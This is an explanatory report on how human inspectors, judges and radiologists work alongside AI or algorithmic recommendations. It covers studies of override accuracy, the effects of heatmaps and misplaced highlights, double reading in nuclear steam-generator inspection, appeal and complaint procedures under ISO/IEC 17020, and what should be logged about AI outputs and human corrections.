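Workers who saw only the AI's score passed more than twice as many defective boards as the AI would have passed alone. The heatmap group did better than the AI overall, and 73.1% of its members beat the AI individually. On average, though, the gain came almost entirely from flagging fewer good boards as defective, and the group passed as many defective boards as the AI did. Since the group overruled nearly all of the AI's wrong outputs, including its two misses, it must have dismissed about two defects that the AI had correctly flagged. Where a missed defect can injure someone, a manufacturer would care more about those dismissed defects than about the good boards saved from scrap.

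Workers typically took about five seconds per board with or without heatmaps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points in the factory.

The advantage of heatmaps over bare scores is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0 points. The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes how people handled only five photographs, the ones the AI got wrong. Another model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

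Defects were also unusually common, at 14% of boards. In a preprint of the paper, Senoner and colleagues argued that the high rate probably had little effect on the comparison between groups, because everyone saw the same images. It could matter more for the comparison with the AI alone, since people who almost never see a defect may stop looking hard for one. The researchers excluded two of the 56 original participants for approving every board. Their conclusions held when they put excluded participants back in, but a factory can't leave such inspectors out of its results.

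### Why the radiologists improved

Senoner and colleagues ran a second experiment, this one in medicine. They asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had a lung lesion, showed one. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled a smaller share of the AI's wrong outputs than those without (50.8% against 57.7%), but their balanced accuracy was higher (83.8% against 79.1%).

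This is because the AI's published rates correspond to 45 right answers and five wrong ones. Heatmaps raised the share of right answers that radiologists followed from 72.4% to 82.1%, a gain of more than four images out of 45. Radiologists also overruled a smaller share of the wrong answers, which lost them about a third of one image.

It's less obvious whether the radiologists should have overruled the AI as often as they did. The AI alone was right on 90% of images, while the formula gives about 79% for radiologists with heatmaps and 71% for those without. But both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, and the AI found only 71.4%. Per 50 images, the heatmap group found about 6.3 of the seven lesions, and the AI found five. The heatmap group also wrongly reported a lesion in about ten images, compared with three for the AI. Missing a lesion is usually much worse than ordering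 an unnecessary scan, so the overrides may have been worth making even though they lowered overall accuracy.

Rearranging the formula gives the AI accuracy below which a group's overrides help, which is w ÷ (w + f). For the four groups it works out as follows:

| Group | w | f | Overrides help if AI accuracy is below | AI's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
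| Siemens, heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 67.6% | 90.0% |
| Radiologists, heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 73.9% | 90.0% |

Only the Siemens workers with heatmaps raised plain accuracy by overruling the AI, and even they would lower it if they treated a model that was right 99% of the time the same way. They might overrule a better model less, but an inspection body shouldn't assume so. Overrides that helped with last year's model could lower accuracy after an upgrade, even if the inspectors are just as skilled.

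### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A heatmap can be wrong even when the AI's verdict is right. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) tested this in two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool. Participants inspected photographs of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars. They first saw a message with the AI's verdict on whether the mould was faulty, then had five seconds to check for themselves. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

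The researchers simulated the AI, writing the verdicts and placing the boxes themselves so that they could control each kind of error. On some faulty moulds, the message correctly reported a fault but the box surrounded an intact bar.

In the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see, a well-placed box cut the error rate from 32.7% to 1.9%, while a misplaced box raised it from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking showed that participants with a misplaced box spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had no box. They looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials, compared with 74.9% without a box. Many seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar, and decided too quickly that the whole mould was fine.

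Misplaced boxes raised f in the formula because participants overruled a correct "faulty" verdict when the evidence offered for it was bad. They checked the AI's reason and drew the wrong conclusion from it, which complicates the usual argument that explanations let people check whether the AI is right for the right reasons. An inspector who finds no fault inside a box has learned that the box is wrong, but still has to examine the rest of the item before dismissing the flag.

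Even with these failures, boxes roughly halved errors across the second experiment, from 24.3% to 12.5%, because 70 trials had a well-placed box and only 15 had a misplaced one. At the same error rates, boxes on faulty moulds would do more harm than good only if over 55% of them were misplaced. However, making highlights more accurate may not reduce the harm in proportion. Müller and colleagues pointed to earlier research in which people relied more on reliable cues, and so made more wrong decisions when one failed.

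Siemens may have been a favourable case. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps (highlights of this general kind), found that they can help but often have no effect or even worsen performance. An inspection body that adds heatmaps therefore has to test them on its own items. The test should include correct flags with misplaced highlights, since scoring only the AI's verdicts would not reveal that problem.

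### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias usually shows up in the formula as a low w. It can lead an inspector to accept a false call, or to repeat the AI's miss by taking the lack of a flag as proof that an item is sound.

In baggage-screening studies surveyed by Müller and colleagues, screeners found more of the items that an aid marked but missed more of those it left unmarked. Aids helped most when people did badly without them, either because the image was difficult or the screener was inexperienced. In breast screening, prompts improved the performance of weaker readers and worsened that of stronger ones. If that also happened in a factory, the same tool could help trainees and hurt the best inspectors, and average performance might hardly change.

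People can also trust an AI too little. Müller and colleagues cited research in which people often contradicted correct automated decisions, with severe losses in performance. In the worked example, 85% of the flags are wrong, so inspectors have good reason to become suspicious. An inspector who has correctly dismissed dozens of flags in a row may give the next one less attention, and it may be one of the 90 real defects. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, linked frequent false alarms to a heavier reviewing burden and disrupted work. So w and f depend partly on the AI's own errors. If a supplier tunes a model to miss fewer defects but raise many more false flags, some of the benefit may be lost when inspectors start to dismiss its flags.

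Fear of blame can produce the same behaviour as excessive trust. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges risk less blame when they follow a recommendation, because they can point to it if the defendant commits a crime.

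An inspector who releases a flagged weld is in a similar position. If the weld fails, the file shows that the AI flagged it and that a named person overrode the flag. Leaving an incorrect flag in place costs the fabricator money but has little consequence for the inspector. Training inspectors about automation bias would not remove this incentive, because an inspector may know the flag is wrong and still prefer not to sign the release.

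### Restaurant inspectors who went elsewhere

In all these inspection experiments, people judged an item already in front of them. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) studied the earlier decision about where to inspect. It evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department and found that two algorithms predicted violations considerably better than inspectors did. The department's decisions did not improve, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations.

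A preliminary draft of the same study, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, describes the design, and the figures in the next four paragraphs come from it. They may differ from those in the final article. For about eight weeks in early 2016, restaurant inspectors in a large American city received lists that mixed three sources in random order:

- restaurants that the inspectors themselves had ranked highest;
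- restaurants with the highest average number of past violations;
- restaurants that a machine-learning model ranked highest, using past violations and data from the review site Yelp.

The city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations. It did not say that an algorithm had picked them, so a dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain what happened next.

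The department scored each violation from one point, for problems such as a building defect, to five, for a serious risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those that each algorithm ranked highly averaged about five points more, the equivalent of one more violation of the most serious kind. The simple average of past violations did about as well as the machine-learning model, although the sample was too small to rule out a large difference.

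Inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as their own. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that these choices did much to shorten journeys, clear overdue inspections, find more serious violations or cover busier restaurants. They couldn't establish the cause, but some evidence suggested that inspectors skipped restaurants that didn't fit their own rules of thumb about where violations occur. Asking inspectors for their reasons at the time might have shown why.

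The size of the algorithms' advantage is uncertain. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so the comparison covers only places they chose to enter. If they skipped algorithm picks they knew to be clean, the remaining picks would be worse than average, making the algorithm look more accurate than it is. Tests in the draft found little evidence that this selection explains the whole gap. An average of past violations also partly reflects how strict the previous inspector was, so a restaurant can rank higher because a strict inspector once visited it.

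For the published article, Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities, and all 55 left considerable authority with inspectors. The article's summary is slightly more favorable to inspectors than the draft, because it describes them as overriding recommendations partly to serve the department's other aims, though without improving outcomes.

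More recent field evidence from taxation is mixed. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports an experiment in which inspectors selected half of Senegal's annual tax audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own, and the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion. Another version of the paper gives 18 points and 89%, so the size of the gap is unsettled, but in both versions the inspectors' selections detected more evasion.

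Inspectors may have pursued audits less thoroughly when they had not picked them, which could explain part of the gap. If so, the algorithm's targets were better than the results suggest. Alternatively, the inspectors may have known things about local firms that were missing from the data.

*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), another study of taxation in Senegal, found that officials using their discretion did worse than an algorithm. It attributed the gap to the officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. Together, the two studies suggest that discretion is valuable where officials know something relevant that the algorithm lacks, and that experienced officials do not always have this knowledge.

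### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The best attempt to measure that extra knowledge comes from the courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss court or commit a new offence and recommended release or detention, but the judges could override it.

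Those overrides are hard to check because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Different judges therefore saw similar groups of defendants, and the lenient judges released people whom stricter colleagues would have detained. The researchers used those outcomes to estimate how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had made the decisions.

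They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise a judge who simply preferred to release more people would have seemed bad at predicting misconduct.

Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, a rise of 15%. When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

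The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups overrode the algorithm about as often, in similar cases, and had similar years of experience, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

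It would be a mistake to apply the 90% figure to inspection, because a judge has to predict what a person will do, while a weld inspector can order another image. But inspectors could plausibly have habits like those of the weaker judges. For example, an inspector might reject every borderline weld for two weeks after an accident at another plant. To identify that inspector, an inspection body would have to compare overrides with what the items later turned out to be, rather than count overrides or years of service.

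### How much discretion inspectors should have

The case for restricting overrides is strongest when an organisation has an accurate AI but can't tell which staff override it well. The choice then depends on the average effect of overrides, which was harmful among the bail judges and among the Siemens workers who saw only scores. The restaurant inspectors also gave up a better prediction for no evident benefit. Angelova and colleagues concluded that most decision-makers might do better to follow the algorithm strictly, though they rejected the idea that one policy is right for everyone.

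The main weakness of a strict rule is that an AI's accuracy can drop suddenly. Senoner and colleagues mentioned dust and changes in lighting as possible causes. Suppose a dirty lens cut the Siemens model's accuracy from 97.5% to 80% for a day. If workers who saw only the AI's score kept overruling it at the same rates, they would raise that day's accuracy to 92%, a gain of 12 points. On a normal day, their overrides lower accuracy by about four points. Broad discretion would therefore raise average accuracy only if the AI failed like this on more than about one day in four. A lens that was dirty that often should be cleaned more regularly. For rarer failures, the factory would usually do better to let inspectors stop the system and inspect by hand.

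That calculation assumes that someone notices the failure. Broad discretion did not help the drug manufacturer in Bhandari's account, because its quality team was free to reject any output but never did. But a rule against overrides would have stopped anyone who did notice the problem from rejecting the output.

Another argument for discretion is that it gives people a reason to make an effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that can give the final decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but the person will work to learn about a case only if there is a reason to. When the organisation needs that work, it becomes more likely to leave the decision with the person, and even to invest less in making the AI reliable. Similarly, an inspector on the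 production line whose opinion cannot change the result has little reason to pick up the vial and swirl it.

This result is theoretical, and the chocolate experiments suggest a limit to it. Participants had the final say on every mould but still searched less when a box marked where to look. Authority may be necessary for effort in some jobs, but it doesn't guarantee effort.

For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 14(4)(d) will rule out a complete ban on overrides, but its wording doesn't appear to stop an inspection body from asking for evidence before an override.

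Separate rules for the two directions of override seem more sensible than one general rule. An inspection body worried about missed defects could let any inspector reject an item that the AI passed, but require new evidence, such as a second image or a measurement, before anyone releases an item that it flagged. In the earlier example, the inspector released 449 flagged items, of which 440 were sound and nine were defective. If gathering evidence took one minute per item, the rule would add about seven and a half hours of work for a chance to catch those nine. A maker of injectable medicine might accept the extra work. The rule would suit restaurant inspections less well, because a false call can close a business, so inspectors there might instead need new evidence before deciding to close one.

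An inspection body could also give more freedom to inspectors whose overrides have proved accurate. This follows most directly from the bail study, but it takes a lot of data. Suppose an inspector sees 50 outputs that the body knows to be wrong and overrules 45 of them. The inspector's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, it takes about 1,000 items of known condition to produce 50 wrong outputs, which is more than eight hours of inspection at 30 seconds per item. The workers at Siemens each saw five wrong outputs, so a single photograph could move a worker's score from 80% to 100%.

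## Second readers, appeals and complaints

An inspection body that lacks the data to judge its inspectors' overrides can have someone else settle each disagreement between an inspector and the AI. A second reader can judge the item without seeing the first result, an arbitrator can compare both results, or a technician can physically retest the item.

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose an inspector reads all 10,000 items in the worked example without seeing the AI outputs. The inspector finds 80% of the defects, fewer than the AI's 90%, and wrongly flags 2% of the sound items. If the two make their errors independently, the results are:

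| | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 72 | 10 |
| Only the AI flags | 18 | 485 |
| Only the inspector flags | 8 | 188 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 9,217 |

The AI alone missed ten defective items, and the AI and the second reader together missed only two. But they disagreed about 699 items, and a second reading can't settle those by itself. Rejecting every item that either one flagged would scrap 683 sound items, while rejecting only those that both flagged would release 28 defective ones.

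If an arbitrator reviewed the 699 disputed items and got 90% of them right, the final result would have about five misses and 77 false calls. That is much better than either reader alone, but it requires the 83 hours of a full second reading, plus the arbitrator's time.

The gain depends on the two readers making different mistakes. Both may miss a faint crack, for example. If the inspector still found 80 defects but caught only four of the ten the AI missed, six defective items would pass undisputed. The arbitrator would also see slightly fewer disagreements. So a low disagreement rate can mean that both readers are good, or that they are wrong about the same items.

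An arbitrator who knows which result came from the AI may defer to it or distrust it regardless of what the image shows. Labelling the results "A" and "B" hides their source and takes little effort, but it doesn't help with a poor image, which misleads the arbitrator as easily as the first two readers.

A physical re-test, such as cutting a weld open, provides new evidence. It is often slow or expensive and may destroy the item, so it suits a few important disputes better than 699 routine ones.

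### How nuclear plants compare two readings

Steam generator inspection in nuclear plants combines all three methods. In a pressurised-water reactor, thin metal tubes separate the radioactive water that cools the reactor from the water that becomes steam. Inspectors pass a probe through each tube to induce small electrical currents, called eddy currents, in the metal. Cracks and wear disturb the currents, and analysts read the resulting signals.

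The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009) describes a trial that copied the field procedure. Argonne National Laboratory built a mock steam generator with 3,600 test sections and had 11 teams analyse its data. In each team, a primary and a secondary analyst analysed the data without communicating with each other. Two resolution analysts then settled any differences, and if they could not agree, an independent analyst from a utility made the final decision. The first two analysts could explain their reports to the resolution analysts but could not change them.

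Resolution analysts reviewed a reported flaw even when both analysts agreed on it, but the analysis ended if both reported "no detectable degradation". The procedure was therefore better at removing false calls than at finding flaws that both had missed. The independent analyst checked only 40 test sections for missed flaws. If both analysts had missed flaws in 1% of the sections, a random sample of 40 would have had about a one-in-three chance of including any of those sections.

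The false-call rate was about 2% near the plates that support the tubes and 0.1% along the open stretches between them. Analysts tended to flag freely when reading data from the first probe, a bobbin coil, and to rely on a rotating "pancake" probe for the final decision. In dented areas, the pancake data could lead them to dismiss real flaws. A second measurement can therefore overturn a correct finding, particularly when everyone assumes the later test is better.

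The most demanding re-test pressurizes a flawed tube while it is still in the steam generator. Under the NRC procedure *Inservice Inspection Activities* (2023), the regulator's inspectors check how the plant chose tubes for this test and whether those tubes met the performance criteria. One target is three times the normal pressure difference between the inside and outside of the tube. The test shows whether the tube is strong enough, which matters more than whether an analyst chose the right defect label. But plants choose from tubes with identified flaws, so the test won't reveal a crack that both analysts missed.

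### Software as one of the two readers

Automated analysis can replace the primary analysts, the secondary analysts or both, according to NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (2016), another Argonne study. The software it examined predated today's machine-learning systems and used signal thresholds and hand-written rules.

The conditions come from guidelines by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded largely by the power industry. According to Argonne's summary, tests on a shared database must show, with 90% confidence, that the software detects at least 80% of flaws in every category. The software must then pass a plant-specific test. The number of false calls is recorded but does not affect the general qualification. The sample can be small, since detecting 11 out of 11 flaws is enough to support a detection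 rate just above 80% at that confidence level.

If software replaces both teams of analysts, the guidelines call for two independent systems. Systems from different vendors may not count as independent if their detection algorithms are similar. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the systems classified the signals.

These conditions are weaker than law because, under the NRC procedure, EPRI's guidelines may not be regulatory requirements at a given plant, and a plant may use a technically acceptable alternative if it documents why. A 2006 draft of EPRI's *Pressurized Water Reactor Steam Generator Examination Guidelines* makes the plant's licensee ultimately responsible for the quality and accuracy of the inspection, so responsibility does not move to the software or its vendor.

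Using software as the second reader was already routine a decade ago. Zetec (2016) cited an EPRI survey in which over 95% of the plants surveyed used automated analysis for the secondary reading. Zetec sells such software, but the practice fits what Argonne found. Software could match or beat manual detection if the plant tolerated more false calls, which a person could later dismiss. It could also miss a signal that a person would plainly see, especially from a kind of damage absent from its test data. A human reader is most useful as a partner in those cases, where a second program built on similar rules is least useful.

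Machine learning is now starting to fill the same role in ultrasonic inspection. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) reported that the Swedish Qualification Centre had qualified a system from EPRI and the Finnish firm Trueflaw to inspect parts of reactor vessel heads alongside human experts. In a 2025 study of welds, *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, Elen judged that machine-learning systems were nearly able to pass the industry's performance tests.

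An AI tool faces lighter requirements when it serves only as a backup reader. EPRI says its reactor-head tool needs no qualification for use in an "oversight (backup) capacity" once people are trained. This makes sense because the qualified human analysis still stands and the tool can only add doubts to it, but only if the analysts work as carefully as they did without the tool. They read data in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut down, and an EPRI specialist told EPRI Journal that it matters whether they are at the start or end of a shift. A tired analyst who knows that software will check the scan may look less closely.

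The same tool also lets a client challenge an inspector. EPRI describes utilities using AI to select a subset of the data so they can review the results of the firm they hired. Without AI, few clients could search miles of scans for a finding worth disputing.

### A prompt to look again: evidence from medicine

A cheaper arrangement is to have the AI prompt the first reader to reconsider. The largest test comes from breast screening, so its results may not carry over to welds or vials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms and could choose whether to use the AI. At least one of the two used it for 260,739 women.

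The prompt, called the safety net, appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. It marked the suspect area and displayed a request to review the decision. It appeared in 3,959 examinations, or 1.5% of the AI group. Radiologists accepted the prompt in 1,077 of them, about 27%. As a result, 541 women were called back for further tests and 204 cancers were diagnosed.

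Overall, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the comparison group, a difference of 17.6% after statistical adjustment. The share of women called back was about the same in both groups. The whole difference can't be attributed to the safety net, because the AI also labelled many examinations as normal, which may have changed how radiologists divided their attention.

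Even without the prompt, the other radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers. The study did not randomise the use of AI, and several of its authors worked for Vara, which makes the software. Radiologists rejected the other 2,882 prompts, and without later follow-up nobody can say how many of those women had cancer.

Still, about one in five accepted prompts led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a high yield for so few interruptions. An inspection body would need a similarly strict threshold for prompts. In the table above, the AI flags 503 items that the inspector passed, and only 18 of them are defective. If the AI prompted the inspector about all 503, the inspector would soon learn to dismiss the prompts.

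### How an inspected party disputes a finding

All these checks happen within the inspection. A fabricator who wants to contest the rejection of a weld is not part of that process and must first find out whether an AI was involved.

In section 5.4 of its 2025 bulletin, UKAS advises inspection bodies to publish how they use AI, how they validated it and how they monitor it. A body could satisfy this with a general statement on its website, without telling the fabricator that an AI flagged weld 14. It might not disclose this in the inspection report either. In NATA's summary of ISO/IEC 17020:2026, the minimum contents of a report include the item, dates, results and an authorised approval, but not the use of AI. The body's own records must identify equipment that significantly influenced the result, so a fabricator who suspects AI was involved should ask the body.

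To support an appeal, the fabricator would want the image, the AI output, the inspector's own finding and the model's known error rates for that type of weld. Clause 7.7 makes the inspection body responsible for gathering the information needed to decide whether an appeal is valid, so the fabricator does not have to prove the case alone. But NATA's summary mentions no right for the appellant to see that information. If an insurer ordered the inspection, the body generally has to treat the results as the insurer's confidential information, and the fabricator may need the insurer's agreement to see them. The fabricator does control the weld itself, which is also evidence, and should avoid grinding it out before the dispute is over.

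The fabricator then has to choose between an appeal and a complaint. ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard for this field, reserves appeals for whoever provides the inspected item, or is itself the thing inspected, and seeks reconsideration of a decision about it. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to make both procedures public, where the previous edition only required them to be available on request. The two differ in ways that matter to the person using them:

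| | Appeal (clause 7.7) | Complaint (clause 7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A decision about the item | The body's inspection activities |
| Who decides or approves | People not involved in the original decision | People not involved in the subject, or another impartial arrangement if resources are short |
| Is the person told the outcome? | Yes | Whenever possible |

A fabricator who thinks the camera mistakes grinding marks for cracks has reason to file both an appeal to get the weld accepted and a complaint to get the camera examined.

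UKAS advises in section 5.5 that the body should consider the results of similar past complaints during its investigation. Five fabricators may each complain about one ground weld, and each complaint looks like bad luck until someone compares it with the others.

The people who decide an appeal must be new to the case, but they can be colleagues of the original inspector. Under clause 7.7, the inspection body remains responsible for every decision in the appeal process, and upholding an appeal means admitting its own error. NATA's summary also doesn't bar the new reviewers from running the same model on the same image and treating a repeated flag as confirmation. To give the fabricator a real second opinion, the reviewers should first judge the image without the AI output, and order another test if the image is inconclusive.

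Finally, the body must acknowledge the appeal and tell the fabricator the outcome, with progress reports if applicable. For complaints about AI outputs, UKAS also requires formal notice that the investigation has ended. If the body changes its report, the new version must identify the one it replaces, so that a buyer with the old one can tell it is out of date. Neither the UKAS bulletin nor NATA's summary requires written reasons or sets a deadline, so a fabricator with a late delivery may find it cheaper to repair a sound weld than to win the appeal.

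An inspector can also use the complaint route, for example if a manager ignores repeated queries about the camera. UKAS advises that a complaint, internal or external, should not lead to discriminatory action against the person who made it. NATA lists a similar ban in the standard's clauses on both appeals and complaints, so this protection is a requirement for accredited bodies. The ban would be harder to enforce against subtler retaliation. Querying many outputs slows an inspector down, and a manager can mark that inspector down for slow work without mentioning the complaint.

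### When one upheld challenge reopens earlier results

Suppose the fabricator wins the appeal because a laboratory cuts the weld open and finds no crack. The inspection body might treat a human inspector's error as an isolated lapse, but with a static model, the same error may affect every result since the model entered use.

One false call does not show that the model is faulty, though. The model in the worked example makes 495 of them per 10,000 items when it works as expected. The body has to find out whether the false-call rate is different for ground welds. It could take 200 earlier ground welds that other tests had shown to be sound and count how many the model flagged. At the usual 5% rate, it would have flagged about ten. If it flagged 40, that would be very hard to explain by chance.

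In section 5.1 of its bulletin, UKAS advises taking an AI system out of service if it gives questionable results, and returning it only after correction and verification. Under section 5.3, the inspection body should assess how significant the problem is, including its effect on previous outcomes, and decide whether the affected work is acceptable. Where necessary, it should notify clients and recall the work. It should also define who can authorise inspections to resume. The bulletin is guidance, but clause 8.5.3 of ISO/IEC 17020:2026 contains nearly the same steps for inspection work that departs from the body's procedures or its agreement with the client. An accredited body that finds such a departure therefore can't treat an impact analysis as optional.

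If the model made false calls, the body can correct its reports, but some fabricators will already have scrapped or repaired sound welds, which leaves the question of who pays. If the model missed defects, the defective welds may already be in use. Re-examining all 9,415 passed items in the worked example would take about 78 hours at 30 seconds each, if inspectors could still find them.

Most bodies would therefore try to narrow the search, perhaps to ground welds photographed by one camera. This saves a lot of work but leaves defects in service if they have misunderstood the cause. They also have an incentive to keep the search narrow, because every client they notify may make a claim.

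Record retention periods also limit the search. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026) requires inspection bodies accredited in Australia to keep records for at least four years, or longer if equipment recalibration intervals, the law or a contract require it. A pressure vessel can stay in service much longer. If someone found a flaw in a model after six years, the images from the first two years might be gone while the vessels were still in use.

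### People with no practical way to object

Neither the inspected party nor a client with a clean report has a reason to dispute a missed defect. The people at risk, such as a patient who receives a vial or a worker beside a boiler, may never learn that an inspection took place.

In theory, these people can complain under both clause 7.8 and UKAS's contestability principle. But in section 5.4 of its bulletin, UKAS asks bodies to give the complaint mechanism to clients, and outsiders can't see the inspection report because it is confidential. A patient would need to suspect the vial, identify the inspection body and question a result they can't see, probably after being harmed.

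The NRC procedure for steam generators gives regulators several ways to look for missed flaws without waiting for a complaint. Inspectors compare the number and size of flaws with what the plant predicted at its previous inspection, and a large difference may mean that flaws were missed earlier. They also follow up leaks of more than three gallons a day and check whether the plant has found the source. They may also watch an analyst review one to five tubes.

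Few other inspections have anything as convenient as a leak to reveal what was missed. To find problems that an algorithm missed at restaurants it ranks as low risk, an inspection body or regulator would have to inspect some of these restaurants at random and pay for visits that mostly find nothing wrong.

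## What is logged and what the log can show

If an inspector visits a low-risk restaurant at random and finds rats, they will want to know what the algorithm predicted about it and from which data. The city may have new data and a new model by then, so nobody can tell unless the system stored the original prediction and the data behind it. Someone deciding an appeal over a weld or reviewing an override needs the same kind of record.

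### One overruled vial, field by field

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging for AI systems, breaks a log entry into a timestamp, an identifier for its source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a mark of severity. It gives a user's override as one example of an event. This settles the format and leaves most of the content open. For the vial in the earlier example, where the AI flagged a speck as a particle and the inspector thought it was an air bubble, a full record might look like this:

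| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Photograph of vial 20417, camera 3 | What did the model have to work with? |
| Model and threshold | Version 4.2, flags at 0.50 or above | Would the same software flag this vial today? |
| Output and confidence | "Particle", 0.71 | What did the AI propose? |
| Explanation shown | Box around a speck near the base | What could have steered the inspector? |
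| First judgement | None; the flag was already on screen | Did the AI change the inspector's mind? |
| Action | Corrected to "air bubble"; override, vial released | What happened to the vial? |
| Reason | "Swirled, speck rose" | What evidence supported the decision? |
| Times | Flag 10:02, query 10:03, decision 10:10 | Was there time to check? |
| Identity and authority | Inspector 12 (query, correction), shift lead 3 (release) | Could these people make this decision? |
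| Ground truth | Laboratory check nine days later: no particle | Who was right? |

The threshold is easy to forget because it isn't part of the model. If the factory raised it from 0.50 to 0.75, this vial would pass even though the photograph and the model hadn't changed. If the log recorded only the model version, the resulting drop in flags would look like cleaner production.

The system should also store the explanation as the inspector saw it. In the chocolate-mould experiments, misplaced boxes led people to dismiss correct verdicts, and a log of only the verdicts would not show that cause. Regenerating the box later is a poor substitute because some explanation methods use random sampling and may highlight a different spot.

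Logged times need careful interpretation, because a short time can mean that an inspector skipped a check, but it doesn't always. Two seconds is too short to swirl a vial, though seven minutes is enough. However, the Siemens workers typically took only about five seconds per circuit board, and those with heatmaps did well.

The ground truth field will usually stay empty because most vials never go to a laboratory. Filling it with the inspector's decision would make every override correct by definition, and the inspector's mistakes would pass into any model the firm later trained with these records as labels. The field should contain "unknown" until someone has examined the item by a better method, and should then include the method used.

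### Why acceptances belong in the log

Logging only overrides saves space but leaves no record of when reviewers agreed with the AI. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to log when reviewers override AI decisions and why. A later passage asks more broadly for a log of human review decisions, including what the reviewer considered. The guidance concerns automated decisions about people, so it doesn't cover most inspections of goods, but an inspection body using it as a model could easily adopt only the narrower request.

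Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online a drug manufacturer whose quality team approved everything. A log of only overrides would have been blank there, and nobody could have sorted the results by site to find the fault. With such a log, it is also impossible to identify an inspector who accepts everything or to calculate an override rate, because the total number of outputs reviewed is missing.

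The 9,415 items that the AI passes in the worked example need records too, even though no inspector looks at them. At two kilobytes per record, the text for the whole batch of 10,000 takes up only 20 megabytes. Photographs of five megabytes each would take up 50 gigabytes, so a firm might keep images of the disputed vials and delete the rest. If a hospital later found glass in a vial that the AI had passed, the firm would no longer have the photograph that could show whether the model missed visible glass or the camera never captured it.

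ISO/IEC acknowledges in its draft that logging costs money and can slow a system down. It also warns that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is a good reason to keep original images for a while, since people can still get an unlogged measurement from an old photograph but not from a log entry of "pass".

### What the rules require

Accredited inspection bodies have the clearest duty to keep both the AI's output and the inspector's correction. Under clause 7.4.4 of ISO/IEC 17020, which is new in the 2026 edition, they must be able to trace an amended record back to earlier versions or to the original observations. According to NATA, they must keep both the original and the amended data, with the date. So if an inspector changes the AI's "particle, 0.71" to "air bubble", the record must keep both entries. NATA's summary of the clause does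 not mention recording why the change was made or who made it.

Clause 7.4.2 calls for records that allow someone to evaluate the inspection process. Letting software overwrite an AI output would be hard to reconcile with that, though an inspection body might argue that the output isn't an inspection record until an inspector adopts it. Thresholds seem to fall under clause 7.5.1, which requires the body to authorise, document and validate changes to its data systems, including changes to software configuration, before using them.

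Draft Annex 22 requires records of human review only for models with reduced testing, and PIC/S asks for confidence scores and the image features behind each decision only during testing. A thoroughly tested model could therefore run for years without anyone storing its confidence scores. However, the manufacturer must also monitor the model's performance regularly and check whether incoming data still resemble the data the model was meant for. Both would be difficult without records from operation.

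Firms that must record human review may find the duty unfamiliar. In Bhandari's experience, most teams have had far more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

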